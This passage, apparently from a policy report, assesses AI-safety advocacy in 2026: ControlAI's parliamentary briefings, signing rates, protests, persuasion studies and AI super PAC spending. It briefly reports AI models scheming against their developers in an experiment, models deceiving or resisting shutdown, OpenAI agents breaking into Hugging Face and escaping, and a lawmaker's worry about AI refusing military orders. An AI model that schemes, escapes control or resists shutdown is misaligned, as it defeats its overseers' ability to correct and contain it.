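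British MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and many members of the House of Lords have none. Of ControlAI's 140 introductory briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. In the United States, briefings are much more often with staff. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that over about nine months ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices. García Martínez recommends trying out new arguments on staff, because they ask more questions than lawmakers do and say plainly what they did not understand.

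A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. The adviser starts with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of signatories, because a lawmaker who sees the names tends to ask why these people are worried rather than asking the adviser, a stranger, to prove that AI could kill everyone. The adviser then explains that an AI system learns its abilities from data, instead of engineers writing them line by line, and that its developers only partly understand the result. To make the danger more concrete, the adviser describes an experiment in which AI models told to pursue a goal schemed against their developers to achieve it. The adviser then argues for regulation by comparing AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. The adviser also brings polls and press cuttings, which lawmakers often ask to keep.

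One of the polls, by YouGov for ControlAI, found that 87% of Britons would require developers to prove their systems safe before release, but that figure does not measure how important the issue is to them.

Most of the objections García Martínez heard were not technical. One staff member said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. Some suspected that chief executives were exaggerating to attract investment. ControlAI replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that other staff gave up valuable shares. Others thought that a state unable to remove suicide videos from the internet could not control something more powerful.

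Another parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, García Martínez began raising practical steps earlier in briefings. ControlAI mainly asks lawmakers to sign a statement of three short paragraphs. In it, signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. They distinguish useful specialised AI from superintelligence, which they say "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

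A signatory therefore endorses less than the campaign sometimes suggests. The text mentions extinction only as a warning made by others, and Labour had already promised the rules in its 2024 manifesto. Supporters can also want quite different things. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed (2026) that success would include serious investment in British AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence.

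After getting a lawmaker's signature, ControlAI goes back with specific requests, such as asking a minister a question or speaking in a debate. It also helps draft speeches and amendments.

### Counting what came of it

ControlAI's headline figures do not give a success rate for its briefings. Andrea (2026), writing for the organisation, reports that it has briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and that more than 110 British lawmakers back its campaign, but the 200 include politicians in other countries. A copy of ControlAI's description of itself from March 2026, kept by Longterm Wiki, gives figures for Britain alone: over 150 parliamentarians briefed and more than 100 supporters. That is about two supporters for every three parliamentarians briefed, though some supporters signed without a briefing.

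The best available signing rate comes from lgonza, whose count runs to May 5, 2026. By then ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings in Britain and had 125 signatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already signed when they met ControlAI later did. If all 160 meetings were with politicians who had not yet signed, the meetings produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 would have come from people who signed by email or before their meeting began. If some of the 160 were repeat meetings, the briefings produced fewer than 78.

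In May 2025 the rate had been one in three, or about 23 signatures from the first 70 meetings. About 55 more signatures came over the next 90 meetings, a rate of roughly 60%, though a few may be from people in the first group who signed later. This fits García Martínez's account, in which the first supporters were the hardest to win and growth sped up after 40 or 50, when members began introducing colleagues. But the higher rate may also reflect who was being met, since people introduced by a colleague who has signed may be half persuaded before they arrive.

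Emails from the public worked much less well. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 messages to politicians, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Some of the messages may have helped secure meetings, which this estimate doesn't count.

Signatures are only an early stage:

| Stage in Britain | Count | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
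| Meetings | More than 160 | May 2026 |
| Signatures on the statement | 125, about 46 of them from MPs | May 2026 |
| MPs sponsoring an amendment on emergency shutdown | 11 | March 2026 |
| MPs and peers asking the prime minister to back a ban | More than 70 | September 2026 |
| Bills to ban superintelligence | 1, which the government opposed | September 2026 |
| Binding law on the most powerful AI | None | November 2026 |

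The 46 MPs are about 7% of the House of Commons. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. By early May the Commons had not considered it.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted his bill and that bills of this kind very rarely become law because they lack government support and parliamentary time. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service were among those who signed a letter supporting the ban. The letter asks for much more than the original statement did, yet 70 members of the two Houses signed it. Only 93 of the statement's 125 signatories sat in Westminster, so this suggests that many supporters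 were willing to go further, although the two lists may not contain the same people.

Debates are easier to get than laws. ControlAI counts two in the House of Lords in January 2026, neither of which could end in a vote. Lord Fairfax, who opened the first, thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary records. He might well have asked for a debate anyway, since he recalled speaking about the subject in his twenties and again two years earlier, and his question to the government quoted a warning by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency. MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, in a side chamber where no votes are possible (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber was scheduled for November 19, 2026, with Ben Lake of the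 Welsh party Plaid Cymru calling for binding rules (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and Andrea credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. Two ControlAI staff and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave evidence. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, the Canadian statement calls superintelligence an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war and asks for an international regime to prohibit it, which makes it bolder than the British statement. Liberal, Conservative and Bloc Québécois members have signed it. The hearings and signatures do not impose any duties on developers.

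lgonza compares the British campaign with eight others and finds it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians, at about 94 a year against 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. Speed of recruitment is a weak measure of influence, though. The comparison that matters most is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which wanted a binding climate law. It got 412 MPs, 64% of the total, to sign a parliamentary motion, while around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. A government bill followed 18 months after the launch, and became the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's campaign had run for longer than that when the government refused to back Sobel's bill.

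A controlled trial would show how much the briefings achieve. ControlAI contacts hundreds of politicians and cannot meet them all at once, so it could randomly choose which to invite this spring and which to invite in the autumn. If the first group asked more questions about AI than the second before the autumn invitations went out, the spring invitations would probably be the reason.

### Extinction or nearer dangers

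When ControlAI first showed its statement to staff and MPs, they said nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 people did. This does not show that plain wording works better than mild wording, because nobody offered a milder text to a comparable group of lawmakers.

ControlAI speaks plainly to lawmakers for two main reasons. The first is honesty. García Martínez argues that if an adviser softens the message for one party, another will find out, and that someone who believes humanity could die does not help lawmakers by hiding that belief. The second is that lawmakers' understanding of the danger affects what they do about it. Andrea argues that countries will not make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence without deeply understanding the danger it poses. A lawmaker who hears only about biological weapons might require companies to screen orders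 for synthetic DNA, which would be useful but would not stop an AI system from escaping control. For the same reason, ControlAI does not support measures that leave the extinction risk unchanged, such as a moratorium on data centres.

Advocates who start with cyberattacks or biological weapons can point out that agencies, budgets and committees already exist to deal with these dangers. A minister can ask intelligence staff whether an AI-assisted attack is plausible, and can act without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. Ministers can also more easily avoid a question about something that does not yet exist. When peers asked in January 2026 about plans to regulate superintelligence, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that its definition and achievability were the "subject of ongoing debate", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

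The debate that Lord Fairfax opened shows how lawmakers respond when the risk is stated plainly. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. Baroness Cass agreed with nearly everything he said, except that she feared there might be less than five years to act. Baroness Bennett began "from a position of some scepticism", citing experts who doubt that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence, and talked about power cuts and undersea cables instead. Baroness Kidron was more concerned about Britain's dependence on American companies. Baroness Harding proposed an inquiry like Mary Warnock's in the 1980s, which produced Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research, a rule that has lasted about 40 years.

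Replying for the government, Lord Leong said that some experts thought human-level AI was possible by 2030, but that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether that gave developers of general-purpose models "a free pass". Lord Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. Plain speaking got the subject discussed, but the government offered reassurance and did not commit to a law.

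The two approaches overlap in practice. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by the serious damage it could do to national security, a subject more familiar to legislators than extinction. In the United States, a cyberattack made loss of control a topical issue. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions after its agents broke into Hugging Face. House members from both parties introduced a bill that would let regulators slow, restrict or shut down a dangerous system. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, its supporters include ControlAI and the AI Policy Network, which puts more emphasis on national security.

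An adviser could sensibly begin with an incident the lawmaker can check and then say plainly where it might lead. Leaving out the possible consequences to get a signature would be a mistake, because the lawmaker might withdraw support after hearing about them from an opponent.

### What legislators know and fear

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians in the early meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot. Many were surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist being switched off. These parliamentarians had agreed to a meeting about AI, so other members may know even less, though some of those may have declined because they already knew the subject.

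American legislators' worries were on display on April 16, 2026, when a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with company executives and academics. An account on the website of one member, the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), names eight members and what they raised:

| Member | Concern or interest |
| --- | --- |
| James Walkinshaw (Democrat) | Federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots |
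| William Timmons (Republican) | Pornographic images of real people |
| John McGuire (Republican) | AI refusing, on moral grounds, to let US forces use lethal force |
| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat) | AI in the war with Iran, energy use and the climate |
| Dave Min (Democrat) | "A revolution" if Congress ignores the effects on people |
| Maxwell Frost (Democrat) | Congress failing to act until it is too late |
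| Eric Burlison (Republican) | How districts can attract AI companies |
| Eli Crane (Republican) | Whether the AI race is "engineering our own destruction" |

Only Crane asked directly about the destruction of humanity. McGuire worried that a model would refuse orders on moral grounds, which is nearly the opposite of loss of control as safety researchers usually describe it. Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told the members, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security concerns.

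Members who are worried still have to think about voters, and few senior staff in Punchbowl's survey expected AI to be among voters' main issues.

The most detailed survey of officials is now history. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, questioned 524 elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT:

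| Local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thought government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

Across both years, 83% of respondents expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation, while 52% did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. The parties largely agreed on AI's likely effects but disagreed more about what government should do, which suggests that a briefing only about dangers would not address the main political disagreement.

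Support for regulation among Republican local officials rose by 25 points in a year. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes, but a product that officials could try for themselves probably raised support more than any briefing campaign could have. Local officials do not regulate frontier developers, and members of Congress face more lobbying and party pressure, so views in Congress may have changed differently.

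### How briefings go wrong

Politicians are usually polite to visitors, so a pleasant meeting is poor evidence of agreement. García Martínez looks for actions that take some effort, such as a public signature, an introduction to a colleague or an offer to host an event. Governments, too, can voice agreement without acting on it. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". Ten months later Sobel complained in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) that the government had still not introduced the promised bill, because of competing priorities.

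Elections and reshuffles can undo years of work. By the time of Lord Fairfax's debate, Kyle had left the technology post. The 125 signatures in lgonza's count included 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and Scotland and Wales held elections two days later. Turnover can also help. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave the AI minister a place at cabinet meetings. In September 2026 the Commons science committee wrote to that minister about OpenAI's escaped agents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Permanent officials and committee staff need briefing too, since they often stay when politicians leave.

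An issue that only one party backs loses its support when that party loses power. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI gives every party the same message, and García Martínez found that a lawmaker's background affected a meeting more than their party did. The risk of AI becoming a one-party issue is greater in the United States, where Senator Bernie Sanders's planned bill to ban superintelligence could make a ban look left-wing to Republicans.

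Claims made in briefings can also go beyond the evidence, especially when lawmakers repeat them from memory. *Cheat sheet*, a volunteer's one-page guide for meetings with legislators, gives Amodei's estimate as a 10 to 25% chance of "civilizational catastrophe". Lord Fairfax told the Lords that Amodei had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10 to 25%. A civilisation can suffer a catastrophe without everyone dying, so an opponent could fairly accuse him of exaggeration. ControlAI's own case for a ban rests on the claim that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably". Nobody has shown how to do this, but many researchers think someone will. An adviser who says "nobody yet knows how" makes nearly as strong a case, and one that is much harder to refute.

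The most serious criticism concerns who pays for the advice. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics argued that this put adherents of one school of thought in the offices that write the law, turned attention from present harms to speculative ones, and encouraged licensing rules that would benefit the leading companies. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and that the offices chose the fellows and directed their work.

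That reply answers the charge of direct instruction, but a funder can also influence advice by choosing which kinds of expert to support. A better defence is that short-staffed legislators will get outside help from somewhere, and industry offers far more of it. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and the figures leave out ControlAI's many meetings with backbenchers, but they make it hard to argue that safety groups dominate the advice reaching government.

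Safety groups have less access to lawmakers than industry does, but their advice can still be wrong, and evaluations of their work need the same scrutiny. The assessment by lgonza recommends more funding for ControlAI. Members of a community that some ControlAI staff founded wrote it, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft. The assessment discloses all of this, and advisers should be as open when they brief a lawmaker. Lawmakers can also check campaigners' claims against material from people with less at stake. For example, the House of Lords Library published a background briefing before Lord Fairfax's debate that takes about 15 minutes to read.

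## Campaigning among the public and in elections

A lawmaker who leaves a briefing convinced still has to answer to voters, most of whom rank AI below other issues. Several campaigns are trying to change that, or at least to make the minority who do care harder to ignore:

| Campaign | What it asks for | What supporters mainly do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI | A treaty pausing the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can make them safe | Join local groups, write to politicians, hold lawful protests |
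| Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Sign and share public statements |
| ControlAI | A global ban on superintelligence | Write to their representatives |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Nonviolent civil disobedience, such as blocking company entrances |

Another campaign, Team Human, launched in autumn 2026 and has had little time to produce results.

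Informing people can convince new ones, while mobilising gets those already convinced to act. Protests are meant to make a dispute visible to people who have not been following it. Most campaigns do more than one of these, but success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

Campaigns could mobilise many more people than they have so far. In *The Argument*'s poll, about 2% of registered voters both thought extinction from AI likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. The United States has roughly 170 million registered voters, so 2% would be more than 3 million people. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence has more than 100,000 signatures worldwide.

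Getting such people to contact politicians can change votes. In a field experiment published in 2015, Bergan and Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get phone calls from constituents supporting an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. That bill was ready for a vote and threatened no large industry. ControlAI's email campaign in Britain, by contrast, got very few MPs to sign a campaign statement. Emails may be easier to ignore than calls, or MPs may care less about such a statement than about a bill they have to vote on.

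A protest can also give lawmakers something to act on. In June 2025, about 60 PauseAI supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused Google of breaking a safety promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing safety test results. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI making the same accusation, though Google said it had kept its commitments. The parliamentarians could sign without supporting a pause because the letter only accused Google of breaking this one promise.

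### What persuasion experiments measured

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for stopping the development of superintelligence. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk about it at Harvard, followed by a longer conversation with a moderator who raised counterarguments. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, about 180 people came and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

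Attendees' mean estimate of the chance of extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because attendees chose among seven ranges, and the median crossed from the 40–60% range into the next one.

Agreement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of two people, and had almost no room to rise further. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%, or by 11 people. The question repeated the wording of the 2023 consensus statement, so it measured concern rather than salience.

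The attendees had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, and there was no control group. Some may have felt obliged to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unconvinced, the results from the 89 who answered both overstate the talk's effect. The differences between newcomers and experts may be the most useful result for campaigners. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. These groups are tiny, but the pattern suggests that talks to people who already follow the subject achieve little.

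*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised study in which people wrote a story about their own lives after a policy failure, with help from an AI system. Participants first answered questions about their circumstances. The system then wrote an opening, worked out how events might affect them, and suggested the next few words whenever they paused. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

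The researchers ran the experiment on cuts to US science funding and on cyberattacks against satellites. They measured how close the danger felt and how much people supported policies against it. The effects below are in standard deviations:

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
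| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The system made both dangers feel closer by about the same amount, but only the satellite story greatly changed what people wanted done. An effect of 0.54 means that about 71% of those who wrote a satellite story supported action more than the average reader of the expert's version. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected larger effects for satellites because the subject divides people less. They also used different questions in the two studies, which could explain part of the gap. In the science study, the effect on policy support was close to zero among people who already knew the issue well.

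Like satellite security, AI risk is unfamiliar to many people, but it is becoming more divisive. Extinction is also harder to tell as a story than a cyberattack, because no narrator would survive to describe it. A campaign could more easily use the method for an AI-assisted attack on a hospital. It would make an unlikely danger feel as close as a likely one, so an honest campaign would also have to tell people how uncertain the danger is.

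The satellite study asked people to rate the issue's importance on a separate scale, so they did not have to rank it above other issues. Hoes and Gilardi randomised headlines about AI extinction but also measured only concern. A better test would show a message to a randomly chosen group and, a month later, ask everyone in the trial to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. If 2% of the control group named AI and the message doubled that to 4%, a trial with about 1,140 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most national campaigns could afford a trial of that size.

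### Disruptive protest and moderate allies

Members of Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices. In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and neither company agreed to stop its work. Many people who want regulation worry that such tactics make the whole cause look extreme.

In experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protest tactics, such as vandalism and blocking highways, made people less supportive of the movement behind them. Participants thought the actions were immoral and identified less with the protesters.

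But a more moderate group in the same movement can gain support. In 2022, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg reported two experiments with 2,772 people. When one faction used disruptive tactics, support for a moderate faction rose, apparently because it looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without disruptive tactics did not have this effect.

Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern after a real protest. They surveyed about 1,400 Britons before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder organisation. The survey had no comparison group, so other climate news could have affected both awareness and support.

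It is unclear whether AI campaigns would benefit in the same way. Friends of the Earth was already well known, while few people could tell one AI campaign from another, so anger at one might spread to all of them. ControlAI's demand is also nearly as drastic as Stop AI's, so any contrast would have to come from how the groups behave, though that is the kind of contrast that mattered in the experiments.

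These studies measured support for groups. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 comes closer to measuring salience, because it tracked news coverage, speeches in Congress and what the public considered the country's main problem. Nonviolent protests moved attention towards civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, while violence by protesters moved it towards crime and order. Wasow estimates that protester violence shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9% in 1968.

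Violence by a supporter is therefore much more dangerous to an AI campaign than protesters blocking a door. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man formerly associated with Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence. If someone had been hurt, journalists and politicians would probably have spent weeks discussing extremism, with very little attention to AI.

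### Allies with other worries

Far more people worry about AI taking jobs, harming children or raising electricity bills than rank extinction among their top issues. An alliance with them would bring numbers, and Schiff's finding that policymakers follow the public mainly on the economic side of AI suggests that politicians would notice. The difficulty is that governments could satisfy most of these allies without making superintelligence any safer:

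| Ally's worry | A measure that would serve both | What could satisfy the ally alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | Reports from developers on how much work their systems do, including AI research | Retraining and income support |
| Children | Safety tests before release, and liability for harm | Age limits on chatbots |
| Data centers | Public records of each site's computing power and main users | Lower bills, or a different site |

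Opponents of data centers have had the most electoral success. On November 3, 2026, they won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Fortune* counted 45 measures, also with one loss, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026).

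The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, which voted 325 to 105 against a measure to require independent reviews, public hearings and written findings for large developments. Greenwood (2026) notes in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the measure would not have affected the big data center the town had already approved. The mayor, who opposed the measure, objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers.

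The other 40 results were not votes on AI risk either. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the main concerns as electricity costs, land use and local control. Opponents also cited water and air pollution. Local measures tend to reach the ballot where people already object to a project, so the figure of 40 out of 41 does not represent the whole country. However, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their own area.

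A campaigner could still welcome the votes for two reasons. Training advanced AI takes enormous computing power, so progress may slow if enough places refuse data centers. Candidates also learn from the votes that opposing a powerful industry can be popular. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates in both parties hurrying to distance themselves from projects that their own leaders had courted.

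The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a company that loses one site can build at another, perhaps in a country with less oversight. A construction limit also treats a data center for video streaming the same as one that trains a dangerous model. And officials can address the complaints directly without requiring any developer to test a model. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, had welcomed data centers as lieutenant governor. As opinion turned, he sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that AI data centers need (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

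We do not know whether the issue of data centers displaces AI risk on officials' agendas. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction did not reduce worry about present harms, but they did not test whether reading about present harms reduces worry about extinction. Researchers could compare legislators who campaigned against data centers in 2026 with similar colleagues who did not, and see which group sponsors more bills on AI testing or loss of control by 2028. Until then, it makes more sense for campaigners on AI risk and opponents of data centers to cooperate on particular measures than to merge their campaigns. For instance, both could support public records of computing power, which would let neighbors find out what a building is for and help regulators find large training runs.

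### When one party owns the issue

In 2023 conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the change since then:

| Share concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Liberals account for the whole change. Conservatives did not turn against the idea, so a campaign seeking their support does not have to win back lost supporters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that in September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Congress, the parties split most clearly over data centers. On Rouhandeh's five-point scale, where 5 means a strong supporter of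 the industry, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

Chance can help decide which party takes up a new issue. In 2019 Macy and colleagues reported an experiment in which several thousand American partisans gave opinions on unfamiliar issues in separate online groups. In most groups, participants could see which party's supporters were agreeing so far. The same position became a Democratic cause in some of these groups and a Republican one in others, depending on who happened to answer early. In the groups without that information, the parties differed much less.

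Politicians can also make real issues partisan. Merkley and Stecula found in 2021 that American news coverage of climate change had carried many messages from Democratic leaders, and that Republican voters became more sceptical after hearing them. This suggests that a famous Democrat who endorses action on AI could reduce Republican support for it somewhat, even if the endorsement is accurate.

Such signals on AI are now strong. Donald Trump defended data centers as opposition to them grew, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). If Republican voters come to see criticism of AI companies as criticism of the president, concern among conservatives could start to fall rather than stay flat.

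Party division makes laws harder to pass and easier to undo. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but a bill still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats passed large climate subsidies in 2022 with no Republican votes, and Republicans cut many of them back in 2025 with no Democratic support.

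It can help when one party takes up an issue, because the party puts it in speeches and on committee schedules. An issue that nobody fights over may go unnoticed. But AI developers plan years ahead, and rules that might disappear after the next election give them little reason to change their plans.

Campaigns can reduce the danger of AI risk becoming a partisan issue by choosing messengers from both parties. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who served in three Democratic administrations, both signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won in June 2026 after defying the White House on AI, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A Republican legislator is likely to learn more from Fiefia's win than from a Democrat's speech.

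### Election money on both sides

Most of the money in American AI politics passes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The network opposes policies it thinks would "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It also wants one national standard to replace state rules.

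The case for a national standard is reasonable, since small companies can least afford to follow 50 sets of rules. Supporters would also say that slower progress harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a new drug. But the proposal has the same weakness as OpenAI's lobbying against state rules, which is that developers would face fewer duties until Congress passes its own.

Meta has concentrated on the states, which have passed most of the binding American rules on AI. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that super PACs funded by Meta were ready to spend $65 million on state candidates.

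Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Its non-profit arm said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that and barred its use in elections. Anthropic's chief executive and staff also gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs, according to *Public First*, a page in Citation Needed's political spending tracker. Critics say the network promotes rules that would benefit Anthropic's business.

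Another fair criticism of the network is that it is secretive about its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculates that at least $5.5 million of its election money came from unnamed donors other than Anthropic. Leading the Future also has a non-profit affiliate that keeps its donors secret, but the network weakens its case for candour from AI companies by hiding its own donors.

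The main contests went as follows. The figures come from Sataua, except for North Carolina's spending, which is from Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026):

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | – | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
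| Florida 25th, House | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana 1st, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Flint conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st, House | $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | – | Buckhout won the primary, then conceded in November, trailing 46.8% to 50.1% |
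| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

The Democrat won all four general elections between a Republican and a Democrat, whichever network had spent money. Party therefore explains these results better than AI does. In Florida, the network that wanted stricter rules lost despite spending more than three times as much as its rival.

Bores, a candidate in the New York primary, is a state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, or 42% of their spending on all primaries. Estimates of the total spent in his favour vary. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, includes other pro-safety groups and puts it at $19 million.

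Leading the Future defeated Bores but gained little in policy. The winner, Lasher, who had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you". Public First did not get Bores into Congress, but the seat went to someone with similar views.

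Win rates in the other primaries overstate both networks' influence. By one count before the last primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, but AI groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway, as Adam Kovacevich of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg. Outside the New York race, Public First spent more on Republicans than on Democrats, according to Citation Needed's figures. That may help keep AI safety from becoming a Democratic cause, but it was an unlucky choice for 2026.

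Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

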